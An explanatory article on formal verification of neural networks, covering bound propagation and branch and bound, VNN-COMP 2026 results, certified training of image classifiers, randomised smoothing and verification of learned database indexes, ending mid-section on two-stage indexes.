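# Neural network verification in computer vision, computer systems and control, and the obstacles to certifying learned controllers

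## What is neural network verification, and how does a verifier reach a proof?

Neural network verification uses mathematical proof to establish what a trained neural network can and cannot output. A verifier is a program that takes a network, a set of inputs and a condition on the output, and tries to prove that the condition holds for every input in the set, including those nobody has tested. Researchers have applied the method to image classifiers, to small networks inside databases and networking software, and to networks that control machines.

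A neural network is a long formula that alternates linear steps, which multiply numbers by fixed weights and add them up, with a simple nonlinear function applied to each result separately. A very common choice is the rectified linear unit, ReLU(y) = max(y, 0), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. Each place where the network applies this function is a neuron, which is "on" when its input is positive and "off" when its input is negative. Once every neuron is fixed as on or off, the formula is linear and easy to reason about. The difficulty is that n neurons allow up to 2ⁿ combinations.

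### Specifications, and why testing does not settle them

A specification consists of the condition to be proved and the inputs for which it must hold. Li, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN*, write it in the standard form F(x) > 0 for every x in a box. A box is a set of inputs with a lower and an upper limit for each variable. F is usually a quantity calculated from the network's raw output. For example, if a classifier should still recognise a picture as a stop sign when its pixels change slightly, F is the score for "stop sign" minus the score for some other class, and the box holds every picture within the allowed change. Each rival class has its own F, and the verifier has to prove them all positive. An input in the box for which the condition fails is a counterexample, and a single counterexample refutes the specification.

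Here is a network with two neurons, small enough to check by hand:

F(x) = 0.2 + ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 0.5), for x between −1 and 1.

Up to x = 0, both neurons are off and F is 0.2. Between 0 and 0.5, only the first is on, and F rises to 0.7. Above 0.5, both are on and their increases cancel, so F stays at 0.7. The specification "F is positive on the whole box" is therefore true, since F never falls below 0.2. Nobody can work this out by inspection for a network with a million weights, so verifiers need a procedure.

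Testing means evaluating F at many points. Here, a thousand evaluations would all return 0.2 or more, which would reasonably convince most people that the specification holds, but they don't rule out a violation between the points. With one input, the gaps are narrow. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 inputs, and its box has 2³⁰⁷² corners, where every value is at one of its two limits. These corners alone are too many to test.

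A more aggressive kind of testing searches for counterexamples. Projected gradient descent, the standard attack, starts from random points in the box, moves each one in the direction in which F falls fastest, and pulls back any point that leaves the box. Finding a counterexample disproves the specification, but failing to find one does not prove it. If the constant in the example is changed from 0.2 to −0.1, the specification becomes false for every x up to 0.1, which is more than half of the box. Yet a search that starts at x = 0.8 never moves, because F is flat there. Using many starting points solves this problem when there is one input, but not reliably when there are thousands.

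The annual competition for these tools gives some evidence of how much a search can miss. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) includes a set of 60 specifications, some of them built to hide counterexamples from gradient search. One tool found 45 counterexamples, while SuperSimple, a deliberately basic entry that searches only by projected gradient descent, found none.

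A verifier is sound if it never reports a false specification as proved. It is complete if, given enough time, it either proves a specification or finds a counterexample. Soundness matters more, because an unsound verifier's proofs may be wrong, while an incomplete verifier only answers "unknown" more often. In *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) report that the developers of PyRAT, a tool from the French research institute CEA-List, claim both properties for ReLU networks. The developer of SobolBox, another entrant, acknowledges that its proofs are unsound. SobolBox estimates the range of the network's output by sampling and optimising, so the estimated range may be too narrow but never too wide.

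### Bounds

Bound propagation computes guaranteed limits on a network's output by carrying limits through the network's operations one at a time. If the lower limit on F is positive, the specification holds.

The simplest version passes intervals through the network. In the example, x lies in [−1, 1], so ReLU(x) lies in [0, 1]. The input of the second neuron, x − 0.5, lies in [−1.5, 0.5], so its output lies in [0, 0.5]. The smallest F that these ranges allow is 0.2 + 0 − 0.5 = −0.3. Because this lower limit is negative, it neither proves nor disproves the property. It is far below the true minimum of 0.2 because interval arithmetic ignores that both neurons depend on the same x. To reach −0.3, x would have to be at most 0 for the first neuron and equal to 1 for the second.

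Linear bound propagation keeps x in the formula. Over the interval [l, u] that a neuron's input can take, the verifier replaces ReLU with two straight lines, one that never rises above it and one that never falls below it. When l is at least 0 the neuron is always on, when u is at most 0 it is always off, and in both cases the lines are exact. The undecided case is l < 0 < u, where

αy ≤ ReLU(y) ≤ u(y − l)/(u − l), for any α between 0 and 1.

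The upper line joins the two ends of the ReLU curve. The lower line passes through the origin, and its slope α is free.

The verifier works backwards from the output, and the sign in front of each neuron decides which line it uses. F contains the first neuron with a plus sign, so a lower limit on F needs that neuron's lower line, αx. The second neuron carries a minus sign and needs its upper line, which is 0.5 × (x − 0.5 + 1.5)/2, or 0.25x + 0.25. Put together,

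F(x) ≥ 0.2 + αx − 0.25x − 0.25 = (α − 0.25)x − 0.05.

The right-hand side is linear in x, so its smallest value lies at one end of the box. With α = 0 that value is −0.3, no better than the interval bound, and with α = 1 it is −0.8, much worse. With α = 0.25 the x cancels and the lower bound is −0.05. This is the best bound any slope can give, because at x = 0 the upper line allows the second neuron an output of 0.25 although the real neuron is off there, and no choice of α removes that error.

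In a deeper network, the verifier repeats this substitution layer by layer until only the inputs remain. It computes the limits l and u for each hidden neuron the same way, treating that neuron as the output. According to Li and colleagues, one pass takes about as much computation as a gradient.

Zhang, Weng and colleagues introduced the free slope in *Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions* (2018), as part of a method called CROWN. Its predecessor, Fast-Lin, used the same slope for both lines. In the example, that slope would be 0.5 for the first neuron, and the limit would again be −0.3. On image classifiers, Zhang and colleagues reported that separate slopes enlarged the perturbation they could prove harmless by up to 26% compared with Fast-Lin. They handled networks of more than 10,000 neurons in about a minute on one processor core, and they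 extended the method to smooth activation functions such as tanh and the sigmoid. Later versions tune the slopes by gradient ascent. Every α between 0 and 1 yields a valid limit, so a poor choice can make the limit looser but never unsound. The bounds are also differentiable, so they can be used while training a network (certified training).

### Splitting

When the lower limit is negative and the verifier has found no counterexample, it can use branch and bound, which splits an undecided problem into smaller ones and bounds each of them, until it has proved them all or one fails.

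The verifier can cut the example's input range at 0. On the left half, from −1 to 0, both neurons are always off and F is 0.2. On the right half, the first neuron is always on and contributes x. The second neuron's input lies in [−0.5, 0.5], so its upper line is 0.5x, and F(x) ≥ 0.2 + x − 0.5x = 0.2 + 0.5x ≥ 0.2. F is therefore positive on both halves, which completes the proof. This one cut raises the lower bound from −0.05 to the true minimum of 0.2. Interval bounds would still give −0.3 on the right half and would need another cut at 0.5. They usually take less computation but require more pieces.

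When there are several inputs, where the verifier cuts the box makes a large difference. Li and colleagues describe two rules. The simpler one halves the longest side of the box. The other multiplies the length of each side by the size of that input's coefficient in the linear bound, then halves the side with the largest product, because that input lowers the limit most. They usually prefer the second rule, though it does not always help.

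Cutting inputs suits problems with only a few variables. For an image, even one cut per input is infeasible, so verifiers cut on undecided neurons instead, with one branch assuming that the neuron is on and the other that it is off. (In the example, cutting on the first neuron happens to be the same as cutting at x = 0.) A ReLU network has finitely many neurons, so this process ends in finitely many linear cases, which standard methods can solve exactly. This makes the method complete for ReLU networks, but not necessarily fast. Finding the smallest perturbation that changes a ReLU network's classification is an NP-complete problem, as Zhang and colleagues note, and no known algorithm is fast on all such problems.

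α,β-CROWN, the tool that Li and colleagues describe, combines these techniques in one run. It builds on CROWN and was developed mainly at the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign. The α stands for the tuned slopes, and the β for a technique that incorporates assumptions about whether a neuron is on or off into the bounds. On a control problem, the tool typically tries projected gradient descent first, because if it finds a counterexample quickly, no further work is needed. It then runs a single pass of bound propagation over the whole box. If that is inconclusive, it starts branch and bound, with further searches for counterexamples inside the smaller boxes. It returns "verified", "falsified" or, when time runs out, "unknown". Much of the method's practical strength comes from using a graphics processor (GPU), which can bound tens of thousands of boxes at once.

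### One form of problem for classifiers, indexes and controllers

The procedure works for any function F, not only a neural network, that can be written as a computation graph, which is a chain of elementary operations that each take their inputs from earlier ones. In the example, the operations are subtracting 0.5, applying ReLU twice and combining the results. Each operation must have known straight-line limits above and below. For a sine the verifier uses tangents and chords, and for a product it uses planes. If x and y both lie between 0 and 1, for instance, then xy is at least x + y − 1 and at least 0, and at most x and at most y. Sines and products matter because they are common in the equations that describe how machines move.

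In control engineering, the plant is the machine or process under control, such as a drone. Its state is the list of variables, such as position and speed, that determine how it moves next under a given control input. The controller, here a neural network, is the rule that turns the state into a control input. Together, the plant and controller form the closed loop, in which each one's output is the other's input. If control input u moves the plant from state x to f(x, u), and the controller is π, then one step of the closed loop takes x to f(x, π(x)).

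That last expression is also a computation graph, made up of the network π and the plant's equations. A verifier can bound it over a box of states to get limits on where the machine will be one step later. The same mathematics applies to the stop sign, where the graph is a classifier followed by a subtraction of scores, and to a learned database index, a network that predicts a record's position in a sorted file. For the index, the box is a range of search keys, and F measures how far the prediction stays inside its permitted error.

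The format also covers sets that are not boxes and specifications with more than one inequality. The verifier proves each condition separately if all of them must hold, but if only one must hold, it needs a positive lower limit for just one condition on each piece of the box, and that condition can vary between pieces. Li and colleagues use the second case to handle sets that are not boxes. They enclose the set in a box and prove that every x in the box either lies outside the set or satisfies the condition. A specification may also compare two runs of the same network, for example to require that a larger input never produces a smaller output.

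Problems written in a shared format can still differ in difficulty. The verifier proves a statement only about the equations in the graph, so the person who writes the graph has to make sure those equations describe the drone.

### Exact solvers

The older approach gives the whole problem to a general-purpose solver. An SMT (satisfiability modulo theories) solver combines logical case analysis with arithmetic. For each neuron, it receives the constraint that either the input is negative and the output is zero, or the input is positive and the output equals the input. It also receives the constraint that F is not positive. If no assignment of values satisfies all these constraints, the specification holds.

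Mixed-integer programming expresses the same choice with a variable a that is either 0 or 1. For a neuron with input y in [l, u] and output z, the constraints are z ≥ 0, z ≥ y, z ≤ ua and z ≤ y − l(1 − a). Setting a = 1 forces z = y, and a = 0 forces z = 0. If a can take any value between 0 and 1, the constraints describe the triangle between ReLU and its upper line. The linear bounds above therefore relax the exact problem, and branch and bound restores precision only where the proof requires it.

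Exact verification used to be slow. Zhang and colleagues report that Reluplex, an early SMT-based verifier, could take several hours on a single example for a network with five inputs and 300 neurons. In the 2026 competition, three tools settled all 186 specifications for networks of that size, the ACAS Xu aircraft collision-avoidance family, with a limit of 116 seconds each. The comparison is rough because the tasks are not identical and the hardware is years apart. Li and colleagues attribute the poor scaling of solvers to their limited use of GPUs and parallel computation, and add that mixed-integer methods only handle functions with particular structures, such as fairly shallow ReLU networks. They develop a rival tool, but the competition results are consistent with their explanation.

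Some verifiers now combine these approaches. NeuralSAT, from George Mason University, organises its search like an SMT solver, learning from each contradiction which combinations to avoid, but uses approximate bounds to find the contradictions. α,β-CROWN uses a mixed-integer solver for some smaller networks.

### Where the tools stand

VNN-COMP, the International Verification of Neural Networks Competition, has compared verifiers every year since 2020. In 2026, eleven teams entered thirteen tools. The organisers ran all of them on rented cloud machines of equal cost, using settings the teams supplied. The regular track had 24 benchmarks with a total of 3,373 specifications, each with a time limit. An extended track added six benchmarks that fewer participants voted for.

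A correct proof or counterexample earns 10 points, a wrong answer loses 150, and "unknown" or a timeout earns nothing. Speed earns no bonus. The organisers then rescale each benchmark so that the best tool on it has 100 points, which makes 2,400 the highest possible total in the regular track. The results for the top five tools, and for the SuperSimple baseline in ninth place, were as follows.

| Tool | Score | Specifications proved | Counterexamples found |
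|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 2344.0 | 1,982 | 1,182 |
| Vibecheck | 2278.6 | 1,947 | 1,161 |
| PyRAT | 1813.6 | 1,586 | 1,093 |
| NeuralSAT | 1725.5 | 1,639 | 998 |
| NNV | 1149.5 | 1,028 | 963 |
| SuperSimple | 665.3 | 544 | 1,007 |

α,β-CROWN settled about 94% of the specifications and also won the extended track, with all 600 points. It had come first in 2025 too, in a field of seven, and VNN-COMP (2021) had already given it the award for the highest score. Vibecheck is a newcomer from Stony Brook University, and its developers created it in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's AI programming tool. Ladner and colleagues conclude, as the organisers had the year before, that the best performers are tools that run linear bound propagation on GPUs inside a branch-and-bound framework.

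Comparing SuperSimple with α,β-CROWN gives a rough idea of how much splitting contributes. Both use the same bound-propagation library and tune the slopes in the same way, but SuperSimple never splits. It proved 544 specifications, while α,β-CROWN proved 1,982. Part of that gap exists because the designers of some image benchmarks had removed every specification that a plain CROWN-style pass could prove.

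There are other reasons to be cautious about the ranking. The α,β-CROWN team proposed or co-proposed seven of the 24 regular benchmarks. The organisers recompute every counterexample, but tools don't have to support a "proved" answer with evidence, and it normally counts as correct unless another tool produces a valid counterexample. On a benchmark of vision transformers (a newer design of image network), the tool ACT returned "proved" on all 200 specifications, while α,β-CROWN did so on 123. The benchmark's proposers had filtered out cases with easily found counterexamples, so other tools were unlikely to contradict ACT. ACT may be better on these networks, but the organisers counted ten of its answers on other benchmarks as wrong, compared with one of α,β-CROWN's.

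The tools differ most on a control benchmark with 80 specifications about the stability of a simulated drone under a neural controller. A small ReLU network approximates the drone's motion. α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck settled all 80 specifications, proving 68 and refuting 12, while no other tool proved any.

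## What has been proved about image classifiers?

Much of the research on neural network verification is about image classifiers, and most of that concerns a specification called local robustness. A classifier is locally robust at a picture if changing each pixel value by at most ε never changes the class it assigns. Researchers became interested in local robustness because of adversarial examples, pictures that an attacker has altered too slightly for a person to notice but that the network misclassifies.

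### Local robustness and certified accuracy

A stored picture usually has 256 levels for each colour value, and networks receive these values rescaled to lie between 0 and 1. Setting ε = 2/255 therefore lets every value move up or down by two levels. For a picture x₀ of class c, the box contains every x with |xᵢ − x₀ᵢ| ≤ ε for all i, and the specification is

f_c(x) − f_j(x) > 0 for every class j other than c,

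where f_j is the network's score for class j. Each difference is a margin. CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, gives nine margins per picture.

Bounding a margin directly can give a much tighter limit than bounding the two scores separately. Suppose the score for "cat" ranges from 2 to 5 within the box and the score for "dog" from 1 to 4. These ranges alone allow a margin as low as −2. But if the cat score is always 1 higher than the dog score, the margin is 1 everywhere, and linear bounds on the difference can prove this.

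Certified accuracy is the share of test pictures that the network classifies correctly and for which the verifier proves local robustness. It depends on the verifier and its time limit as well as on the network, since a picture counts as a failure if the verifier runs out of time. With a sound verifier, certified accuracy can therefore be lower than the true share of robust pictures, but never higher.

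The proofs concern particular test pictures whose correct class is already known. For a new picture, a verifier can still show that the network's answer is constant within the box, but not that the answer is right. The certified accuracy is an estimate of how often the answer will be both constant and right, provided new pictures resemble the test set.

### Training a network so that it can be verified

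Ordinary training uses only the training pictures themselves to lower the network's loss, a measure of its error. Adversarial training uses the worst picture that projected gradient descent can find in the box around each one. Because the search may miss the true worst case, this loss can be too low, and even a network that resists attacks well may be very hard to verify.

Certified training puts the verifier's bounds into the loss. Its simplest form, interval bound propagation (IBP), uses the interval bounds from the previous section. Gowal and colleagues made it a practical training method in 2018. A linear layer with weights W and constants b turns a box with centre m and half-width r into one with centre Wm + b and half-width |W|r, where |W| contains the absolute values of the weights. ReLU then acts on both ends of each interval. The loss uses the lower limit of each margin, so it is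 never below the true worst-case loss. Computing the bounds takes roughly as much computation as two ordinary evaluations, but they are very loose at first, so developers usually start with ε near zero and raise it gradually.

The two-neuron network from the previous section shows how far apart these losses can be. If F is the margin between two classes and the loss is the usual ln(1 + e⁻ᶠ), the true minimum of F, 0.2, gives a worst-case loss of 0.60. The interval bound of −0.3 gives a loss of 0.85, and an attack stuck on the flat part, where F is 0.7, gives only 0.40.

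Newer methods mix the two. De Palma, Bunel and colleagues introduced MTL-IBP in *Expressive Losses for Verified Robustness via Convex Combinations* (2024), with the loss

(1 − λ) × adversarial loss + λ × IBP loss.

Setting λ = 0 gives adversarial training, and setting λ = 1 gives pure IBP. The true worst-case loss lies between the two, so some value of λ matches it, about 0.43 in the example. In practice, developers choose one λ for the whole training run, so the match is only approximate. They then use a stronger verifier, with linear bounds and branch and bound, to prove properties that can't be proved with intervals alone.

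### Six recent networks

The 2026 verification competition included a benchmark called Challenging Certified Training. Its proposer, Konstantin Kaulen of RWTH Aachen University, used MTL-IBP to train six convolutional networks, which he describes as state of the art. He ran α,β-CROWN on 10,000 test pictures for each network, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per picture. TinyImageNet, the harder of the two collections, has 200 classes and pictures of 64 by 64 pixels. Ladner and colleagues give these results:

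| Pictures and ε | Network | Standard accuracy | Certified accuracy | Timeouts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | CNN-7 | 83.54% | 66.04% | 6.58% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Wide CNN-7 | 85.37% | 60.28% | 14.33% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | CNN-7 | 57.19% | 35.49% | 1.34% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Wide CNN-7 | 57.74% | 34.60% | 1.32% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | CNN-7 | 41.21% | 27.81% | 2.36% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Wide CNN-7 | 41.89% | 28.35% | 4.01% |

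The network in the top row misclassifies about 16 of every 100 test pictures without any perturbation. The verifier proves robustness for 66, finds counterexamples for about 11 and leaves about 7 undecided. Networks trained only for accuracy classify more than 95% of CIFAR-10 pictures correctly. At 8/255, still only about 3% of the full brightness range, the network misclassifies more than 40% of unperturbed pictures.

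Because some checks timed out, it is unclear with this verifier and time limit whether the wide or the narrower network is more robust at 2/255. The wide network has the lower certified accuracy, but if every undecided picture were robust, its figure would rise to 74.61%, against 72.62% for the narrower one. Across all six networks, 2,994 of the 60,000 checks timed out, taking about 35 days of computing time.

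For the competition, Kaulen selected ten pictures per network, three of which had timed out in his own runs. α,β-CROWN settled 38 of the resulting 60 specifications, with 27 proofs and 11 counterexamples. Vibecheck settled 33, including one that no other tool settled, for which it found a counterexample in about four seconds. No tool settled 21 of the 60.

Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, question how much of the apparent progress in certified training is real. They tuned old and new methods with the same automatic procedure and compared them over the full range of trade-offs between standard and certified accuracy. IBP and an early successor, CROWN-IBP, performed substantially better than earlier publications had reported. At larger perturbations, progress had stalled, and some of the best trade-offs still came from older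 methods.

They also recommend training networks that take little computation to verify, rather than raising certified accuracy by giving the verifier more and more time. The 35 days of timeouts support that advice, as does their admission that a fair comparison takes more computing power than many groups have.

### Why accuracy and provability conflict

One possible reason is that robustness conflicts with accuracy. If two pictures of different classes differ by no more than 2ε in every value, their boxes overlap, and no classifier can classify both correctly and robustly. This does not seem to be the main problem for CIFAR-10. Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues reported in *A Closer Look at Accuracy Versus Robustness* (2020) that any two training pictures of different classes differ by at least 0.21 in some value. This is more than three times 16/255, the largest difference at which boxes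 with ε = 8/255 would meet. A classifier that is both accurate and robust on these pictures therefore exists in principle, but it is difficult to find one by training and then prove that it is robust.

The need for proof adds its own cost, because the loss penalises a network for the looseness of the bounds as well as for real errors. In the two-neuron example, training can raise the interval bound of −0.3 by shrinking the weight on the second neuron from 1 to 0.3:

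F(x) = 0.2 + ReLU(x) − 0.3 × ReLU(x − 0.5).

The interval bound is now 0.2 − 0.15 = 0.05, so even the method that needs the least computation proves the specification. But the old function levelled off at 0.7, whereas the new one keeps rising and reaches 1.05 at x = 1. If the flat part was needed to classify some pictures correctly, the network has lost accuracy without becoming more robust, since the minimum is still 0.2.

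The same pressure acts on every layer of a large network. Interval half-widths grow with the absolute values of the weights, so contributions that cancel in the real computation add up in the bound. Training against intervals favours small weights and neurons that stay on or off throughout the box, and both restrict the functions the network can represent. Mixed losses reduce this pressure but leave more neurons undecided, which the verifier has to split. This may explain why the wide network at 2/255 gained almost two points of standard accuracy while its timeouts more than doubled.

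### Larger and different networks

Other competition benchmarks cover architectures closer to those in use. A benchmark's existence shows only that tools can read the network and that somebody considered the task worth attempting. α,β-CROWN obtained these results in 2026:

| Benchmark | Specifications | Proved | Refuted | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Residual networks, CIFAR-100 | 200 | 127 | 33 | 40 |
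| Residual network, TinyImageNet | 200 | 139 | 38 | 23 |
| Small vision transformers, CIFAR-10 | 200 | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| VGG-16, ImageNet | 18 | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| Simplified YOLO detector | 72 | 66 | 0 | 6 |
| Binarised traffic-sign networks | 45 | 0 | 36 | 9 |

These shares are not certified accuracies, because the proposers had removed instances that were easy to prove from the residual-network and transformer benchmarks. They had also removed instances with easily found counterexamples from the transformer benchmark, so the absence of refutations there is little evidence of how robust its networks are.

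A vision transformer divides a picture into patches and computes how strongly each patch should influence the others, which involves products and exponentials as well as ReLU-like functions. The team that develops α,β-CROWN proposed two vision transformers for verification, but had to shrink the design considerably. The two networks have two and three layers and about 70,000 parameters, whereas the smallest model in the paper that introduced vision transformers had 12 layers and 86 million parameters. The team also replaced the standard layer normalisation with batch normalisation, which is a fixed linear step once training has finished. The networks classify only 59.78% and 62.21% of CIFAR-10 pictures correctly, and the specifications allow a change of just 1/255. The team added an IBP term, weighted at 0.01, when training one network and used adversarial training alone for the other.

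Even on these small models, α,β-CROWN left 77 specifications undecided after 100 seconds each, and Vibecheck left 89. ACT claimed 200 proofs on this benchmark, taking about a second for each, but these proofs are doubtful for the reasons given in the previous section. Seven of ACT's ten known wrong answers came from a benchmark on sheared digits, described below.

VGG-16 is much larger, with 138 million parameters and 150,528 input values, yet α,β-CROWN proved all 18 specifications. These allow changes to anywhere from one pixel to all of them. Fifteen proofs took less than half a minute each, and the other three took about 18 minutes each. The number of parameters is evidently a poor guide to difficulty. Difficulty depends more on how many neurons the permitted change leaves undecided, and a change to a few pixels may leave very few. Eighteen specifications are also far too few to show how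 often VGG-16 is robust on ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes.

YOLO is a family of object detectors, which locate and name the objects in a picture. The competition version takes pictures of 52 by 52 pixels and replaces the main part of YOLOv2 with a much smaller network. It proposes five bounding boxes in each of 169 grid cells. The specification holds if, for every allowed perturbation, at least one of these 845 boxes still predicts the right object with enough confidence. α,β-CROWN proved 66 of the 72 cases. The specification does not rule out detections of objects that are not there, which can also be dangerous, for example if they cause a car to brake for a nonexistent pedestrian.

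The traffic-sign networks had the worst results. Their weights and many of their intermediate values can only be +1 or −1, which saves memory and energy on small devices but makes the networks hard to bound, because an undecided neuron can jump between −1 and +1. The benchmark has three networks, three pictures for each, and perturbations of 1, 3, 5, 10 and 15 levels. No tool proved any of the 45 specifications. α,β-CROWN found counterexamples for 36, Vibecheck for 22 and PyRAT for one. Two of these networks recognise more than 95% of German traffic signs correctly, so a network can be accurate on ordinary test pictures and still fail under small changes.

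### Randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing gives up certainty in exchange for scale. It builds a new classifier from an existing one by adding random noise to the picture many times and returning the most frequent answer. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter proved an exact guarantee for this procedure in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019). Suppose the noise is Gaussian with standard deviation σ, and the original classifier returns class c with probability at least p, where p is more than one half. Then the smoothed classifier still returns c after any change whose Euclidean length is less than

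R = σΦ⁻¹(p),

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution. Euclidean length here means the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all the values.

The proof uses the least favourable classifier that returns c with probability p, which has a flat decision boundary. Moving the picture a distance r straight towards that boundary lowers the probability from p to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − r/σ), which stays above one half as long as r is less than R. With σ = 0.5 and p = 0.9, for example, R is 0.64.

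This argument doesn't depend on the network's internals, so it works for networks of any size or design that can be run often enough. The probability p has to be estimated, and Cohen and colleagues used 100,000 noisy copies of each picture to get a lower limit on p that has at most a 0.1% chance of being wrong. On ImageNet, they reported a certified accuracy of 49% for changes of length up to 0.5. Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues raised this to 71% in *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!* (2022). They removed the noise with a diffusion model, a type of image generator, and then passed the picture to an ordinary classifier, without retraining either network.

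The 71% is not directly comparable with the 66.04% on CIFAR-10, because the sets of allowed changes have different shapes. A change of length 0.5, spread evenly over the 150,528 values of an ImageNet picture, moves each value by a third of one brightness level. Covering every change of up to 1/255 per value would require a length of about 1.52. But length 0.5 also allows a single value to move by half the full range, which a limit of 2/255 per value excludes.

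Smoothing's guarantee applies to the smoothed classifier, not the original, and certifying one picture takes tens of thousands of evaluations. More noise allows a larger radius but hides detail that the classifier needs. Despite these drawbacks, no bound-based verifier has produced comparable certified accuracies on full-size ImageNet pictures. The verification tool NNV and its successor n2v now also include a statistical method based on conformal prediction, which uses sampled data to estimate limits on a network's output. According to its developers, this method scales better than their exact analysis but gives only probabilistic guarantees.

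### Fog, camera movement and other real changes

A box around a picture, or a ball in the case of smoothing, is easy to describe mathematically but is a poor match for the changes that occur in front of a camera. Blending every pixel with white approximates light fog and changes a black pixel by the full strength of the blend, so a box of 8/255 covers a haze of only about 3%. Moving a picture sideways by one pixel can turn a black value beside an edge white, which is far outside any box in the table of six networks. The box also contains a vast number of speckled patterns that no lens would produce. Local robustness is a reasonable specification against an attacker who can edit the digital picture slightly, or against small sensor noise with a known limit, but it guarantees little under changes in weather or viewpoint.

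The developers trained the traffic-sign networks on German signs and also tested two of them on Belgian and Chinese signs from classes that the collections share. The larger network's accuracy fell from 96.45% on the German signs to 88.17% on the Belgian signs and 81.50% on the Chinese signs. A proof about small pixel changes to a German sign would not have predicted this drop.

A verifier can handle some real changes to an image if the specification describes them directly. A simple model of white fog has one variable, the strength t, and produces the picture (1 − t)x₀ + t. Adding this formula in front of the classifier creates a problem with one input instead of thousands, which makes it practical to split the range of t. However, real fog is thicker in front of distant objects, so a more faithful model would also need the distance to each part of the scene.

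MetaRoom, another competition benchmark, takes this approach to camera movement. Its developers recorded dense three-dimensional maps of indoor scenes, from which they can calculate what a camera would see at any nearby position. The classifiers distinguish 20 kinds of object. For each specification, the developers move the virtual camera along one axis or turn it about another, record the lowest and highest value each pixel takes, and use these limits as the box. Three tools each settled 99 of the 100 specifications, proving 93 and finding counterexamples to 6.

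The movements are small, for example 0.00001 metres or 0.00025 degrees. Covering one metre of travel with intervals that extend 0.00001 metres in each direction would take 50,000 proofs. The box is also much larger than necessary, because it lets 5,376 pixel values vary independently, while the pictures along the camera's path form a curve with a single variable. The proofs remain valid because the box contains the whole curve, but a counterexample may be a picture that the camera could never take. The six refuted specifications therefore don't necessarily reveal a real failure. Hu, Liu and colleagues, who developed MetaRoom, also applied randomised smoothing directly to camera movement in *Robustness Certification of Visual Perception Models via Camera Motion Smoothing* (2022).

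Many image changes have no convenient formula, but a generative network can model them. In the competition's distribution-shift benchmark, a generator receives a picture of a handwritten digit and a few numbers that control how the digit is sheared, or slanted. Its output goes to a digit classifier, and the verifier treats the two networks as one. The picture stays fixed while the control numbers vary around an average value. Six tools settled all 72 specifications, proving 64 and refuting 8.

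The competition's cGAN benchmark applies a similar idea to road scenes. A generator draws a vehicle at a requested distance, and a second network estimates the distance from the picture. The estimate must stay close to the requested distance. These networks have up to 68 million parameters but only five inputs, which are the distance and four numbers that control the surroundings. Two tools settled 20 of the 21 specifications, proving 8 and refuting 12.

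Generators allow verifiers to check realistic changes to an image, but the proof covers only the pictures that the generator produces for the chosen range of inputs. If the generator never learned to draw wet roads at dusk, the proof does not cover them. Developers can compare generated pictures with real ones to check how well the generator covers the conditions they care about, but this comparison tests only samples, so it can miss gaps in that coverage.

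## What has been proved about neural networks in databases?

Some neural networks in databases allow much broader proofs than image classifiers do, because they have few inputs and the database itself can compute the correct answers. A proof about an image classifier covers small neighbourhoods of particular pictures. Researchers have tried to verify three kinds of database network. A learned index takes a key, such as an order number, and predicts where in storage the record with that key lies. A cardinality estimator takes a query and predicts how many rows it will return. A learned Bloom filter takes an item and predicts whether it belongs to a given set.

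### The learned index

Databases often keep records sorted by key and find them with a B-tree, a search tree that narrows the range of keys at each branch. In *The Case for Learned Index Structures* (2018), Kraska and colleagues proposed using neural networks instead. A record's position in a sorted file rises with its key, and a network can learn to predict the position from the key. The prediction only has to be close, because the database can search around it.

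The search range depends on the network's largest error. If the error never exceeds 100 positions, the record is in one of 201 cells. Binary search halves the candidates with every comparison, so it needs about 8 comparisons to find the record. Binary search over a million keys needs about 20.

Finding the largest error for the stored keys doesn't require a verifier. Kraska and colleagues ran their models on every stored key and used B-trees wherever the error was too large. But the prediction can be arbitrarily far off for keys that aren't in the file, and these keys matter in range queries. A request for all orders from 1,000 to 2,000 has to start where order 1,000 would be, even if no such order exists. If the network predicts a distant position, a search only near that position misses the start of the range. The database can avoid this by using only models whose output never falls as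 the key rises, or by widening the search until it encloses the key, but both take extra effort.

He, Wei and colleagues (2022), in *Characterizing Neural Network Verification for Systems with NN4SYSBENCH*, give a specification that covers absent keys too. If K₁, K₂, … are the stored keys in order, P(Kᵢ) is the position of Kᵢ and ε is the permitted error, the network F must satisfy

P(Kᵢ) − ε ≤ F(k) ≤ P(Kᵢ₊₁) + ε for every k from Kᵢ to Kᵢ₊₁.

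For example, if keys 8 and 14 are neighbours at positions 1 and 2, and ε is 100, the prediction for every key from 8 to 14 must lie between −99 and 102.

### Covering every key

Each of these specifications has a box with a single variable, and the boxes lie end to end, so together they cover every key between the lowest and the highest in the file. An example from He and colleagues has 150,000 keys and about as many specifications. The same approach is infeasible for a picture, which has far too many inputs to split. It would also need a correct label for every box, including the vast majority that contain only noise, whereas the sorted file gives the right answer for every interval of keys.

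When He and colleagues ran α,β-CROWN on up to 800 intervals, the running time grew in proportion to the number of intervals because the tool checked them one at a time. They suggested checking many at once.

The proof also applies only to the file as it was when the proof was done. Inserting a record moves every later record by one position, so a few hundred insertions near the beginning could push the error past a margin of 100 for most of the file. A database that changes often would need frequent new proofs or some other way to correct for the shift.

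### Two-stage indexes

Kraska and colleagues' index is made up of multiple models. In the usual design, a first model takes the key and selects one of several second-stage models, which then predicts the position. Each second-stage model has to learn only part of the curve, so the models can be very small and quick to train.

This selection complicates verification because bound propagation needs a fixed sequence of operations, whereas the first model's output determines which operations come next. If that output could range from 3 to 5 for some interval of keys, the verifier must check several second-stage models, each on the keys that might reach it. Most tools accept only a single network and cannot represent this kind of branching.

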